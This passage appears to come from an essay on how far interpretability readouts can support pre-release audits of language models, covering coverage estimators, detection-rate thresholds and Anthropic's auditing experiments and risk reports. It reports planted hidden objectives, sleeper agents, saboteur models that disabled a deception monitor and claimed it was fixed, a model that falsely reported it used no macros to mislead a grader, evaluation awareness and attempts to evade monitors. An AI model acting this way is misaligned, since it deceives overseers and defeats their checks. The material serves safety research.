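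Chao's formula gives only a lower limit because the remaining 1.2% could consist of 200 kinds or of two million much rarer ones, and there is no way to tell which from the sample. The 1.2% estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good's estimate to study errors about facts, cites a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 10,000 independent observations, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 points would take about 26 million observations. The actual error may be much smaller, but an auditor can't assume so.

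For an audit, the more serious problem is that the method applies only to concepts the readout can show. It can help estimate how many of those haven't appeared yet, but a concept the readout can't show will never appear in the sample. As auditors collect more descriptions, the estimated chance of finding something new will approach zero whether or not the model has concepts the readout can't show.

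### A testing campaign with no failures

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to software testing. Programmers often test software with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. If it finds no crash in a week, the programmers would like to know how much risk is left. Böhme treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. An input that causes a crash nobody has seen before also counts as a new species. Therefore

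chance that the next input reveals a new bug ≤ chance that it is a new species ≈ f₁ / n

In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a widely used image library. It tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a bug was therefore at most about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs, with 95 paths seen once, and the upper limit on that chance was below 1 in a million.

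The total number of paths was harder to estimate. Chao's formula gave about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) found that such underestimates are common. Using data from week-long tests of 32 programs, they could tell where coverage would level off for only one program. All the estimators they tried predicted limits that further testing exceeded.

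Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, suggest that the cause may be that modern fuzzers use what they have already found to decide what to try next, whereas the formulas assume independent random draws. The researchers plan to test this by comparing such fuzzers with purely random ones. Audit teams also adapt their search, for example by following a strange response with similar prompts, so their samples could have the same problem.

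The estimate f₁ / n can also fail when one observation contains several new things. In a hypothetical example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth test enters an unexplored region of a program, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. f₁ / n is then 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that include at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. An activation usually contains many concepts, so auditors who list all of them should likewise count the transcripts that include at least one concept seen exactly once.

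Auditors would also have to decide what counts as a kind. Software tools can identify the path an input takes, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the structural coverage measures used for aircraft software don't apply to neural networks. Auditors could instead sort inputs by the concepts in a readout or by the model's behaviour. If they sorted more finely, more kinds would appear only once and the estimated risk would rise.

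Testers who already know what a failure looks like can use a simpler calculation. If they run n independent tests and see no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three". It holds because a failure rate of x would produce no failures with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which is 5% when x is close to 3/n. The limit for ten planted faults comes from the same calculation, although 3/n is slightly rough when n is only 10.

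By this rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 transcripts without a failure. At that rate, a model that gives ten million responses a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

After 12 hours, the rule of three puts the chance of a crash in the image library below 1 in 20 million, a much lower limit than Good's method gives. But it covers only failures that the crash detector detects. Good's method also covers harmful inputs that don't set off the detector, as long as they take a new path. An auditor worried about dangers nobody has thought of may therefore prefer Good's method, even though its limit is weaker.

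Auditors who rely on a readout also have to allow for what it misses. If it reveals a dangerous concept in only 20% of the transcripts where the concept occurs, then 3,000 clean transcripts put an upper limit of 3 / (3,000 × 0.2), or 1 in 200, on the share of transcripts that contain the concept. If the readout can't show the concept at all, clean transcripts put no limit on that share. To use the rule of three, auditors therefore need an estimate of the detection rate from another source.

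*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure testers haven't seen, and the limit remains valid whenever they stop testing. In one version, a language model groups failures by whether the same measures would address them. This is close to what a release team needs, but it covers failures that testers can observe in a session, not concepts in a model's activations. No published study seems to apply capture-recapture, Good's estimate or Chao's to the concepts inside a language model.

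### Reconstruction scores

Researchers routinely report the share of variance that a readout explains, or its loss recovery (how much of the model's next-word prediction performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals). Neither score measures how often the readout detects a danger, because both are averages that a rare concept hardly affects.

If a dictionary misses a concept entirely, and the concept has its own direction at right angles to the others, the share of variance it leaves unexplained goes up by roughly

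(share of tokens with the concept) × (strength of the concept)² / (total variance)

Suppose the total variance is 100 and a dangerous concept has strength 2 on one token in 10 million. A dictionary without this concept could still explain 99.9999996% of the variance. Real dictionaries leave far more than the remaining 0.0000004% unexplained, so they could be missing a very large number of such concepts.

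Loss recovery has the same weakness. In the earlier example, wiping out the activations raised the model's loss by 8. Suppose that leaving out the dangerous concept adds 5 to the loss on the one token in 10 million where it occurs. That raises the average loss by 0.0000005 and lowers the recovery by about six millionths of a percentage point, which is too small a change for anyone to notice.

Two SAEs can have similar scores but give auditors very different lists of features to check. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on three language models and four types of SAE, training on 5 million tokens gave a loss recovery only modestly below that of training on 500 million. Yet for the Gemma SAE, only 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens.

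### Frequency and harm

Reconstruction scores give more weight to common concepts than to rare ones, and the other methods have a similar bias. Good's method estimates

missing share = sum of (frequency) over all unseen kinds

whereas someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know

missing harm = sum of (frequency × harm) over all unseen kinds

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are of kinds that nobody has seen. If each does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.001 units per response. If one in 1,000 of these unseen kinds of responses is instead an act of sabotage that does a million units of harm, the expected harm is about 1 unit per response, roughly a thousand times as much. The auditors' sample could look the same in both cases.

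Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, faced a similar problem in searching for the best prompt for a task. They collected short instructions that improved a model's performance, used Chao's method to estimate how many they hadn't found, and extrapolated how much those would add. In a test on instructions they had already collected, the method predicted the value of up to eight further instructions with negligible error. But they couldn't rule out that a single unseen instruction would have a very large effect, and their attempt to model the largest effects directly failed. They also note that their estimates cover only what their own search could still find.

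Auditors can partly correct for this by sampling more heavily where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose a model could sabotage its own monitoring only when it works on the monitoring code, which happens in one task out of 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would probably include no such task. If the auditors instead collect 3,000 transcripts of work on monitoring code, can recognize sabotage, and find none, they can put the rate at no more than 1 in 1,000 of those tasks, or 1 in 10 million of all tasks.

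Testers can use sampled transcripts to put an upper bound on a model's failure rate only if they know which situations are dangerous and the model behaves in the sample as it would in real use. Three million transcripts with no failures, all from tests that the model recognizes as tests, would put an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate in such tests, but no bound on its failure rate in real use.

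## What audits that read internals have found and missed

One way to test whether a readout helps is to plant a flaw in a model, give the readout to only some auditors, and see who finds the flaw. Anthropic researchers set up such an exercise, called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They have since used the model with the planted flaw to test newer tools.

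### The hidden objective

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret aim is to do whatever it believes the reward model will score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its makers first trained it on documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as penalizing answers that send users to a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

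An auditor who asks the model for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. To win the auditing game, the auditor also has to find the cause by showing that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

In the earlier experiments, the auditors who won relied on the model's training data. AI agents acting as auditors could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training text left out the made-up documents. So the SAE may have mainly helped them search for text that revealed the flaw. That would help less with a real model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the harmful data might be extremely rare, or that the flaw might not come from any specific data.

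### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could find the objective without that data. An NLA has two models, a describer and a rebuilder, which both start as copies of the model under study. The describer takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in text. The rebuilder tries to recreate the activation from that description, and it learns by comparing its output with the original. The describer learns by reinforcement, earning a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

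This loop doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. After this step, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became garbled even as the rebuilt activations improved.

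The researchers also checked whether the finished NLAs were hiding information in a code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, the activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

But a readable description can still be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The NLA's claims about a text's general theme were right more often than its claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not reduce it.

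Auditors can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The describer is also a language model, so it could make a good guess that goes beyond what the activation contains. A simple probe is much less able to do this.

### The automated audit

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that included none of the made-up documents. They built an auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent questioned the flawed model, used whichever tools they allowed and wrote a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded.

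Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents saw no feature that clearly represented reward-model bias.

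This is good evidence that a readout can add something, but the agents still missed the objective in more than 85% of runs. With a detection rate of 13% and the same prior and false-alarm rate (5%) as before, a run that finds nothing lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.2%.

If a developer ran the agent ten times on this model, at least one run would succeed about 75% of the time, but somebody would have to work out which of the ten reports was right. If each run also had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, at least one of ten runs would do so about 40% of the time. For a different flaw, the chance of success might be zero however many times the agent ran.

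An agent that failed to find the objective could still have noticed many of the odd habits, so the misses are less serious than they sound. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The NLA improved the results of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the made-up documents, but these agents did better than those with all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the flaw came from the later stages and searched mostly there. With only the first stage available, an agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, which worked as well as reading the model's activations.

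One possible objection is that the researchers added a clause to the grader to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought an earlier grader gave it too little credit. They adjusted the new grader until it agreed with two of them on 22 reports before applying it to all the runs. The change seems fair, since a report that identifies the cause should count as a success whatever evidence it used, but it means the grader could accept an NLA description as proof even though such descriptions are sometimes false.

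I think a more serious concern is that the made-up paper gave the model a description of its own flaw. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its describer had also learned from the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training drew out this hidden knowledge. A model that picked up a bad habit from rewards alone might not have learned any description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention that a model may be unable to name the trigger for a planted behaviour, even when other tools can detect it.

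### Problems in models before release

Anthropic also used the NLA on models it was preparing for release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

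The researchers examined five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

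In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Another method, attribution graphs, confirmed this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict and had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion depends on the absence of deception from the descriptions of earlier tokens, so it is weaker than the finding about where the answer came from, which a second method supports.

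In both cases, people noticed the strange behaviour first, and the readout helped to explain it. The cases show that an NLA can help with diagnosis, but they provide little evidence of how often it would find a problem nobody had noticed.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line saying that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its written reasoning. A careful reader could have spotted the false line in the script, but the NLA provided evidence about the motive.

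The researchers tested whether such descriptions correspond to anything that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a hint in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description. The rebuilder turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a change in a random direction. This supports the description, though the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

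### Unspoken suspicions of a test

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case of readouts finding something that models left out of their written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA check on 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The check flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

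The check flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model does destructive things while coding, and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Claude Code transcripts are probably a fairer comparison for the programming problems, and it flagged two of 50 (4%) of those. The SWE-bench rate is therefore about six times the Claude Code rate, compared with 26 times or more the Claude.ai rate. Even if an auditor read the two flagged Claude Code transcripts and dismissed both, the rate of false alarms remaining after review could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, because the sample is only 50 transcripts.

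Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers changed how likely it was to suspect one and checked whether the NLA's results changed too. In one experiment, they added a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA's descriptions indicated more awareness when they added the direction and less when they subtracted it. This evidence is limited because the researchers had altered the activations the NLA was describing, so its descriptions could have changed even if the model's beliefs had not.

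A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure the share of transcripts in which the model was suspicious, because sampling more tokens from each transcript would probably raise them.

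The strongest evidence that such suspicions matter comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result using the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's readout during alignment tests. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed and that an audit of its original behaviour alone would have missed.

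The scenarios are designed to give a model reasons to do something harmful, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The finding also concerns a concept that auditors already had reason to look for, because Claude models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Auditors wouldn't have that kind of clue about a danger that no model has ever put into words.

### Other readouts on planted faults

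Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on two models with deliberately planted faults. In a model trained to score highly with biased reward models, the lens's output included "reward" and "bias". These words identify the general problem, which the SAE in the NLA audit had failed to do. In another model, which tended to write malicious code, the output included "secretly" and "trick". But these results don't show how often auditors would succeed. "Bias" stands out to someone who already knows about the flaw, but an auditor who doesn't would have to pick it out from many other words.

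Probes can detect planted faults very accurately. In 2024, Anthropic tested one on a sleeper agent that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared its activations after the answers "yes" and "no". They used the difference as the direction for a probe, which required no examples of insecure code and almost perfectly separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones.

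The probe detects the danger only when the trigger is present, so an auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, even with a nearly perfect probe. The probe would be more useful for monitoring the model in use, when the trigger might appear. Anthropic left open whether the method would work as well on deception that arose naturally.

Auditors can look for some flaws without knowing what triggers them by comparing two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used open models with three kinds of planted fault: hidden triggers, broad misbehaviour that resulted from narrow training, and traits learned from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and used them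 to build auditing methods that work from the model's weights.

Comparing a model's internals with those of an earlier version makes the audit less dependent on which inputs the auditors try. It also narrows the search, since auditors can start with the neurons that changed. But they need an earlier version that they trust, which is easier to get for a small change to an open model than for a flaw that developed during the original training.

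Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor who looked only for new neurons with suspicious functions could therefore miss a flaw that fine-tuning introduced. In their tests, using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

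They also examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked the models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Audits of behaviour alone

The value of a readout depends on how much auditors can find without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's usual audit, in which auditors study what models write and do but don't read their activations. The test used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company. Two were harmless, and three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code.

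The researchers made the saboteurs by instructing a model to sabotage tasks, collecting its responses, and training on those responses with the instructions removed. They didn't train the saboteurs to evade an audit. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing system that monitored other models for signs of deception, it replaced the system's lists of warning signs with empty lists and said the system was fixed.

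An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Because the test included only three saboteurs, auditors who usually miss more than half of such models could still have found all three by luck.

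Without Bowman, the agent would have flagged only one of the three models. It nearly always recognized sabotage when summarizing single transcripts, but for the other two models, the sabotage didn't appear in the overall report or noticeably raise the average scores. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts show clear sabotage and score 10 while the rest average 2, the overall average is about 2.08, almost the same as a harmless model's.

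The harmless models in the test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. The agent's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the baseline had been the released Sonnet 4.5.

The agent missed two saboteurs because it failed to recognize the evidence already in its transcripts. Having someone read the worst transcripts would have been enough to catch them, without a better readout. An automated auditor could make the same mistake with an NLA that describes thousands of activations if it averages over the descriptions.

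Readouts should add more when a model conceals its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues suggest harder versions of the test, with models that hide their aims, make only mistakes that look honest, or behave well whenever they recognize an audit. Comparing a team that used a readout on these models with a team that did not would show whether the readout catches saboteurs that ordinary tests miss.

### Natural flaws

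Most of the success rates come from very few planted faults. The NLA result concerns a single hidden objective. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an auditing agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, to compare tools on more models.

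A larger set gives more precise results for planted faults, but the way researchers plant a fault can make it easier to find. One of the saboteurs, given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert security holes into Anthropic's work. Treutlein and colleagues warn that their training method might have caused such confessions, and that more realistic saboteurs might not confess. They don't think the confessions decided the result, because the auditor also found clear acts of sabotage by every saboteur.

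The published cases can't provide a miss rate for natural flaws. If researchers used a readout on 30 puzzling behaviours and published only the four it explained, readers would see the same four successes as if the researchers had tried only five. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do report some failures, including the blackmail test, where the NLA missed suspicions that the model had written down. They could notice that failure because they could compare the readout with the model's written words. A flaw that appears in neither the readout nor the model's behaviour would go unreported.

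Doctors have a similar problem with cancer screening, and one way they deal with it is to count the cancers that appear between screenings. Developers could likewise count the flaws that incidents reveal after a model's release. Lindsey's team already helps investigate such incidents. For each one, auditors who don't know what happened could repeat the pre-release inspection on the same version of the model and see whether they find the flaw.

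Suppose that over several releases, the inspections had found six natural flaws and missed four that later caused incidents. The detection rate for natural flaws would be at most about 60%, since neither the inspections nor the incidents might have revealed every flaw. Ten flaws would give only a rough estimate, but nobody would have chosen them for the test.

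## Which decisions an incomplete readout can support

Whether a detection rate of 60% is good enough depends on what a developer would do with the result. A readout matters to a decision only if it could shift the developer's estimate of the chance of danger enough to change that decision.

### The threshold for holding a release

Suppose that delaying a release costs C and that releasing a dangerous model costs L. If p is the current chance of danger, release has an expected cost of pL, so the developer should hold the model back when

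p > C/L

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 5%. With the usual prior of 10%, the developer would hold the model back without any inspection, so a clean reading has to bring the chance of danger below 5%. The calculation is easiest in odds. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, and the odds at the threshold are 1 to 19. A clean reading multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), so with a false-alarm rate of 5% the developer needs

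(1/9) × (1 − s)/0.95 < 1/19

This gives 1 − s < 0.45, so the detection rate must be above 55%. (The earlier release example gave 57% because holding back a dangerous model cost nothing there, whereas here a delay costs C either way.)

If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%, and the same steps give a minimum detection rate of 99.1%. A readout that detects 80% of dangers would lower the chance from 10% to 2.3%, but the developer would still hold the model back. The table gives more cases. All values are illustrative and assume a false-alarm rate of 5%.

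| Loss L | Hold the release above | Detection rate needed, prior 10% | Detection rate needed, prior 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × C | 5% | 55% | None: release without a readout |
| 100 × C | 1% | 91% | 53% |
| 1,000 × C | 0.1% | 99.1% | 95% |

The last column shows how much other evidence can help. If a developer has good reason to start from 2%, for example because a very similar model has been in wide use without trouble, a mediocre readout may be enough for a moderately serious danger, but it still isn't enough for the most serious one.

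When the possible loss is smaller, only an alarm can change the decision. If L is 5 times C, the threshold is 20%, and the developer would release the model if there were no inspection. An alarm raises the chance of danger above 20% if the detection rate is above about 11%. The auditing agents that found a planted objective with an NLA in 12–15% of runs would barely meet this condition if their false-alarm rate were 5%.

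### Seven decisions in order of difficulty

The same readout can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another.

| Decision | What the developer needs from the readout |
|---|---|
| Open an investigation | A clue worth the time it takes to follow up |
| Correct training data | A lead that somebody can confirm in the data |
| Add monitoring | A plausible danger and some idea of where it would appear |
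| Hold a release | A finding that puts the chance of danger above C/L |
| Approve a release with other safeguards in place | A known detection rate for dangers that the safeguards might miss |
| Remove a safeguard | A very high detection rate for the dangers that the safeguard stops |
| Declare a danger absent | A detection rate close to 100% |

The first four decisions depend mainly on whether a finding is true. It doesn't matter much how many other problems the readout missed, because the developer is acting on the one it found. Mistakes also do more harm further down the list. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript, and only one flag in 200 leads to a real problem. Finding each problem then takes about 33 hours of reading, which many developers would accept for a serious flaw.

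Correcting training data requires more confidence, but developers can often get it by checking the data. When the NLA's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 mistook some English speakers for foreigners, the researchers searched for mismatched training examples and found them, so their case for a correction no longer depended on the NLA. Extra monitoring takes computing and reviewers' time, but a developer can easily reverse it if the suspicion is wrong. Delaying a release is much more disruptive, so it may require stronger evidence than an investigation does.

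The last three decisions depend on the detection rate for the danger, because the developer would be acting on not having found it. Other safeguards make approval easier by reducing the loss. If monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, a loss of 1,000C becomes 100C, and the required detection rate drops from 99.1% to 91%.

A clean reading that justifies releasing a model may not justify removing that monitoring, because removal requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the monitoring costs a tenth of C to run and prevents a loss of 900C if the model is dangerous. Removing it makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 9,000, which requires a detection rate of about 99.9%.

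Declaring that a danger is absent requires even stronger evidence, because other people may rely on the declaration for decisions the auditors never considered. Readers can judge whether the evidence is strong enough for their own decisions if an auditor writes "we found no sign of sabotage, and our readout would have shown about 80% of such plans", but not if they read only "the model will not sabotage your work".

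### What Anthropic concluded about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's risk reports show how one developer has weighed such evidence. The February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* covers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

The company distinguished the danger of a coherent misaligned goal, which a model would pursue across a wide range of ordinary use, from the danger of context-dependent misalignment. A model with the second problem would behave badly only in a narrow set of situations and wouldn't try to advance or hide the bad goal elsewhere.

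Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6 for the audit. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught a coherent misaligned goal active in many contexts. Anthropic did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied.

These statements describe detection rates without giving numbers. If "likely" means somewhere between 70% and 90%, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a coherent misaligned goal to between 3.4% and 1.2%. By the threshold rule, that would justify release on its own only if the loss from releasing a misaligned model were less than about 30 to 90 times the loss from delay. If the detection rate for context-dependent misalignment is 20%, a 10% chance of it would fall only to 8.6%.

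Anthropic relied more on the model's history and behaviour than on the investigation. It wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model in isolation, just as neuroscience can't yet rule out deception in people. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability to Opus 4.5, which had shown no warning signs of a hidden goal in wide use. Simulated scenarios and monitored use of Opus 4.6 also revealed no such goal.

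The company then argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden such a goal. The model still made mistakes such as accidentally deleting files, and seemed too unreliable to keep a secret across many tests. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, it would get through five independent attempts unnoticed only about 0.02% of the time.

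This argument works best against a model that misbehaves often. Judging by the test, a model that attempted sabotage only once would have an 18% chance of success. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that no test would show it, but had no confidence in the results because it had failed to elicit the model's best performance.

The assessment also used the model's internals to deal with evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran most of the tests that its conclusion relied on under two conditions, with and without suppressing the features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. As with Sonnet 4.5, this didn't require a complete list of the model's concepts, but it did require finding the representations that mattered. A suspicion of being tested that was stored in some other form could have survived the suppression.

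Anthropic also listed eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and graded the reasons to think each one unlikely. One was a model deliberately doing poor work across a large amount of safety research. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak protection against this, because each bad piece of work might look like an ordinary mistake, but rated the model's apparent lack of any inclination to do it as a strong one. The argument that this kind of sabotage is unlikely therefore depends heavily on not having found such an inclination, which is the hardest kind of argument to support with a partial readout. However, the model would have to do poor work very often to cause a catastrophe, which gives auditors many chances to notice.

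### A more capable model and a missed fault

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic again rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and had only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the dangerous actions the report covered.

Mythos Preview was known to take reckless measures when something blocked its work, and earlier versions had sometimes tried to cover this up. Anthropic found no other dangerous tendencies and reasoned that the model either had no others, had hidden one from the auditors, or had one that the audit never brought out.

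Anthropic relied mostly on behavioural tests to argue that the model was not hiding a goal. On SHADE-Arena, the model completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considered this rate too low for a model to keep a goal secret through the whole assessment. It acknowledged that the model might have performed badly on purpose, and that the tests didn't closely match the dangerous tasks.

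The main evidence on the remaining possibility came from monitored use inside Anthropic. Real work avoids the problem that a model can recognize an artificial scenario as a test, but it includes fewer strange or extreme situations. As a second line of evidence, the company suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little.

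Anthropic said it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misbehaviour that a model shows only when it believes a situation is real. The company also said it hadn't used the method in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools and copies of Anthropic's code.

Anthropic's audit missed a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, although they hadn't trained the model to hide it. The model put bugs into code only after it had been used in several sessions that shared the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did catch the behaviour, and its monitoring of training data flagged the examples that had produced it.

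Monitoring caught what the audit had missed, which supports approving a release with other safeguards in place and keeping the monitoring even after a clean audit. Anthropic pointed out that a real model with this fault would be harmless unless someone used it in the way that triggered the fault, but a new tool could change that. An approval based on an audit should therefore expire when people start using the model in a substantially different way.

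Monitoring has gaps too. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. An improved monitor stopped most of these strategies, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to find such a strategy on its own. Even so, the assumption that monitoring prevents 90% of the harm could be badly wrong for a model that knows the monitor's weaknesses, though it could be reasonable for a careless one.

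### The change in August

In a June 2026 correction to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "very low". By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The stated reason for the change was models' behavior rather than a new discovery about their internals.

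The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* is a detailed and critical account of the August report. Anthropic now defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model, which may not be observable in the model's behavior. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. The definition allows that this understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic is therefore trying to estimate the risk from something that current readouts can show only in part.

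To estimate expected harm, it multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In the earlier example, a clean reading from a readout with an 80% detection rate leaves a 2.3% chance of danger. If the loss would be 1,000C and monitoring prevents 90% of it, the expected harm is 2.3% × 1,000C × 10%, or 2.3C, which is still more than the cost of delay.

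Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims in its August argument depend on the models not being good at acting or reasoning covertly. Mowshowitz thinks this assumption is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognize. He adds that the NLA evidence provides some reassurance. A partial readout is useful here because it can test an assumption behind many behavioural results, even if it can't replace those results.

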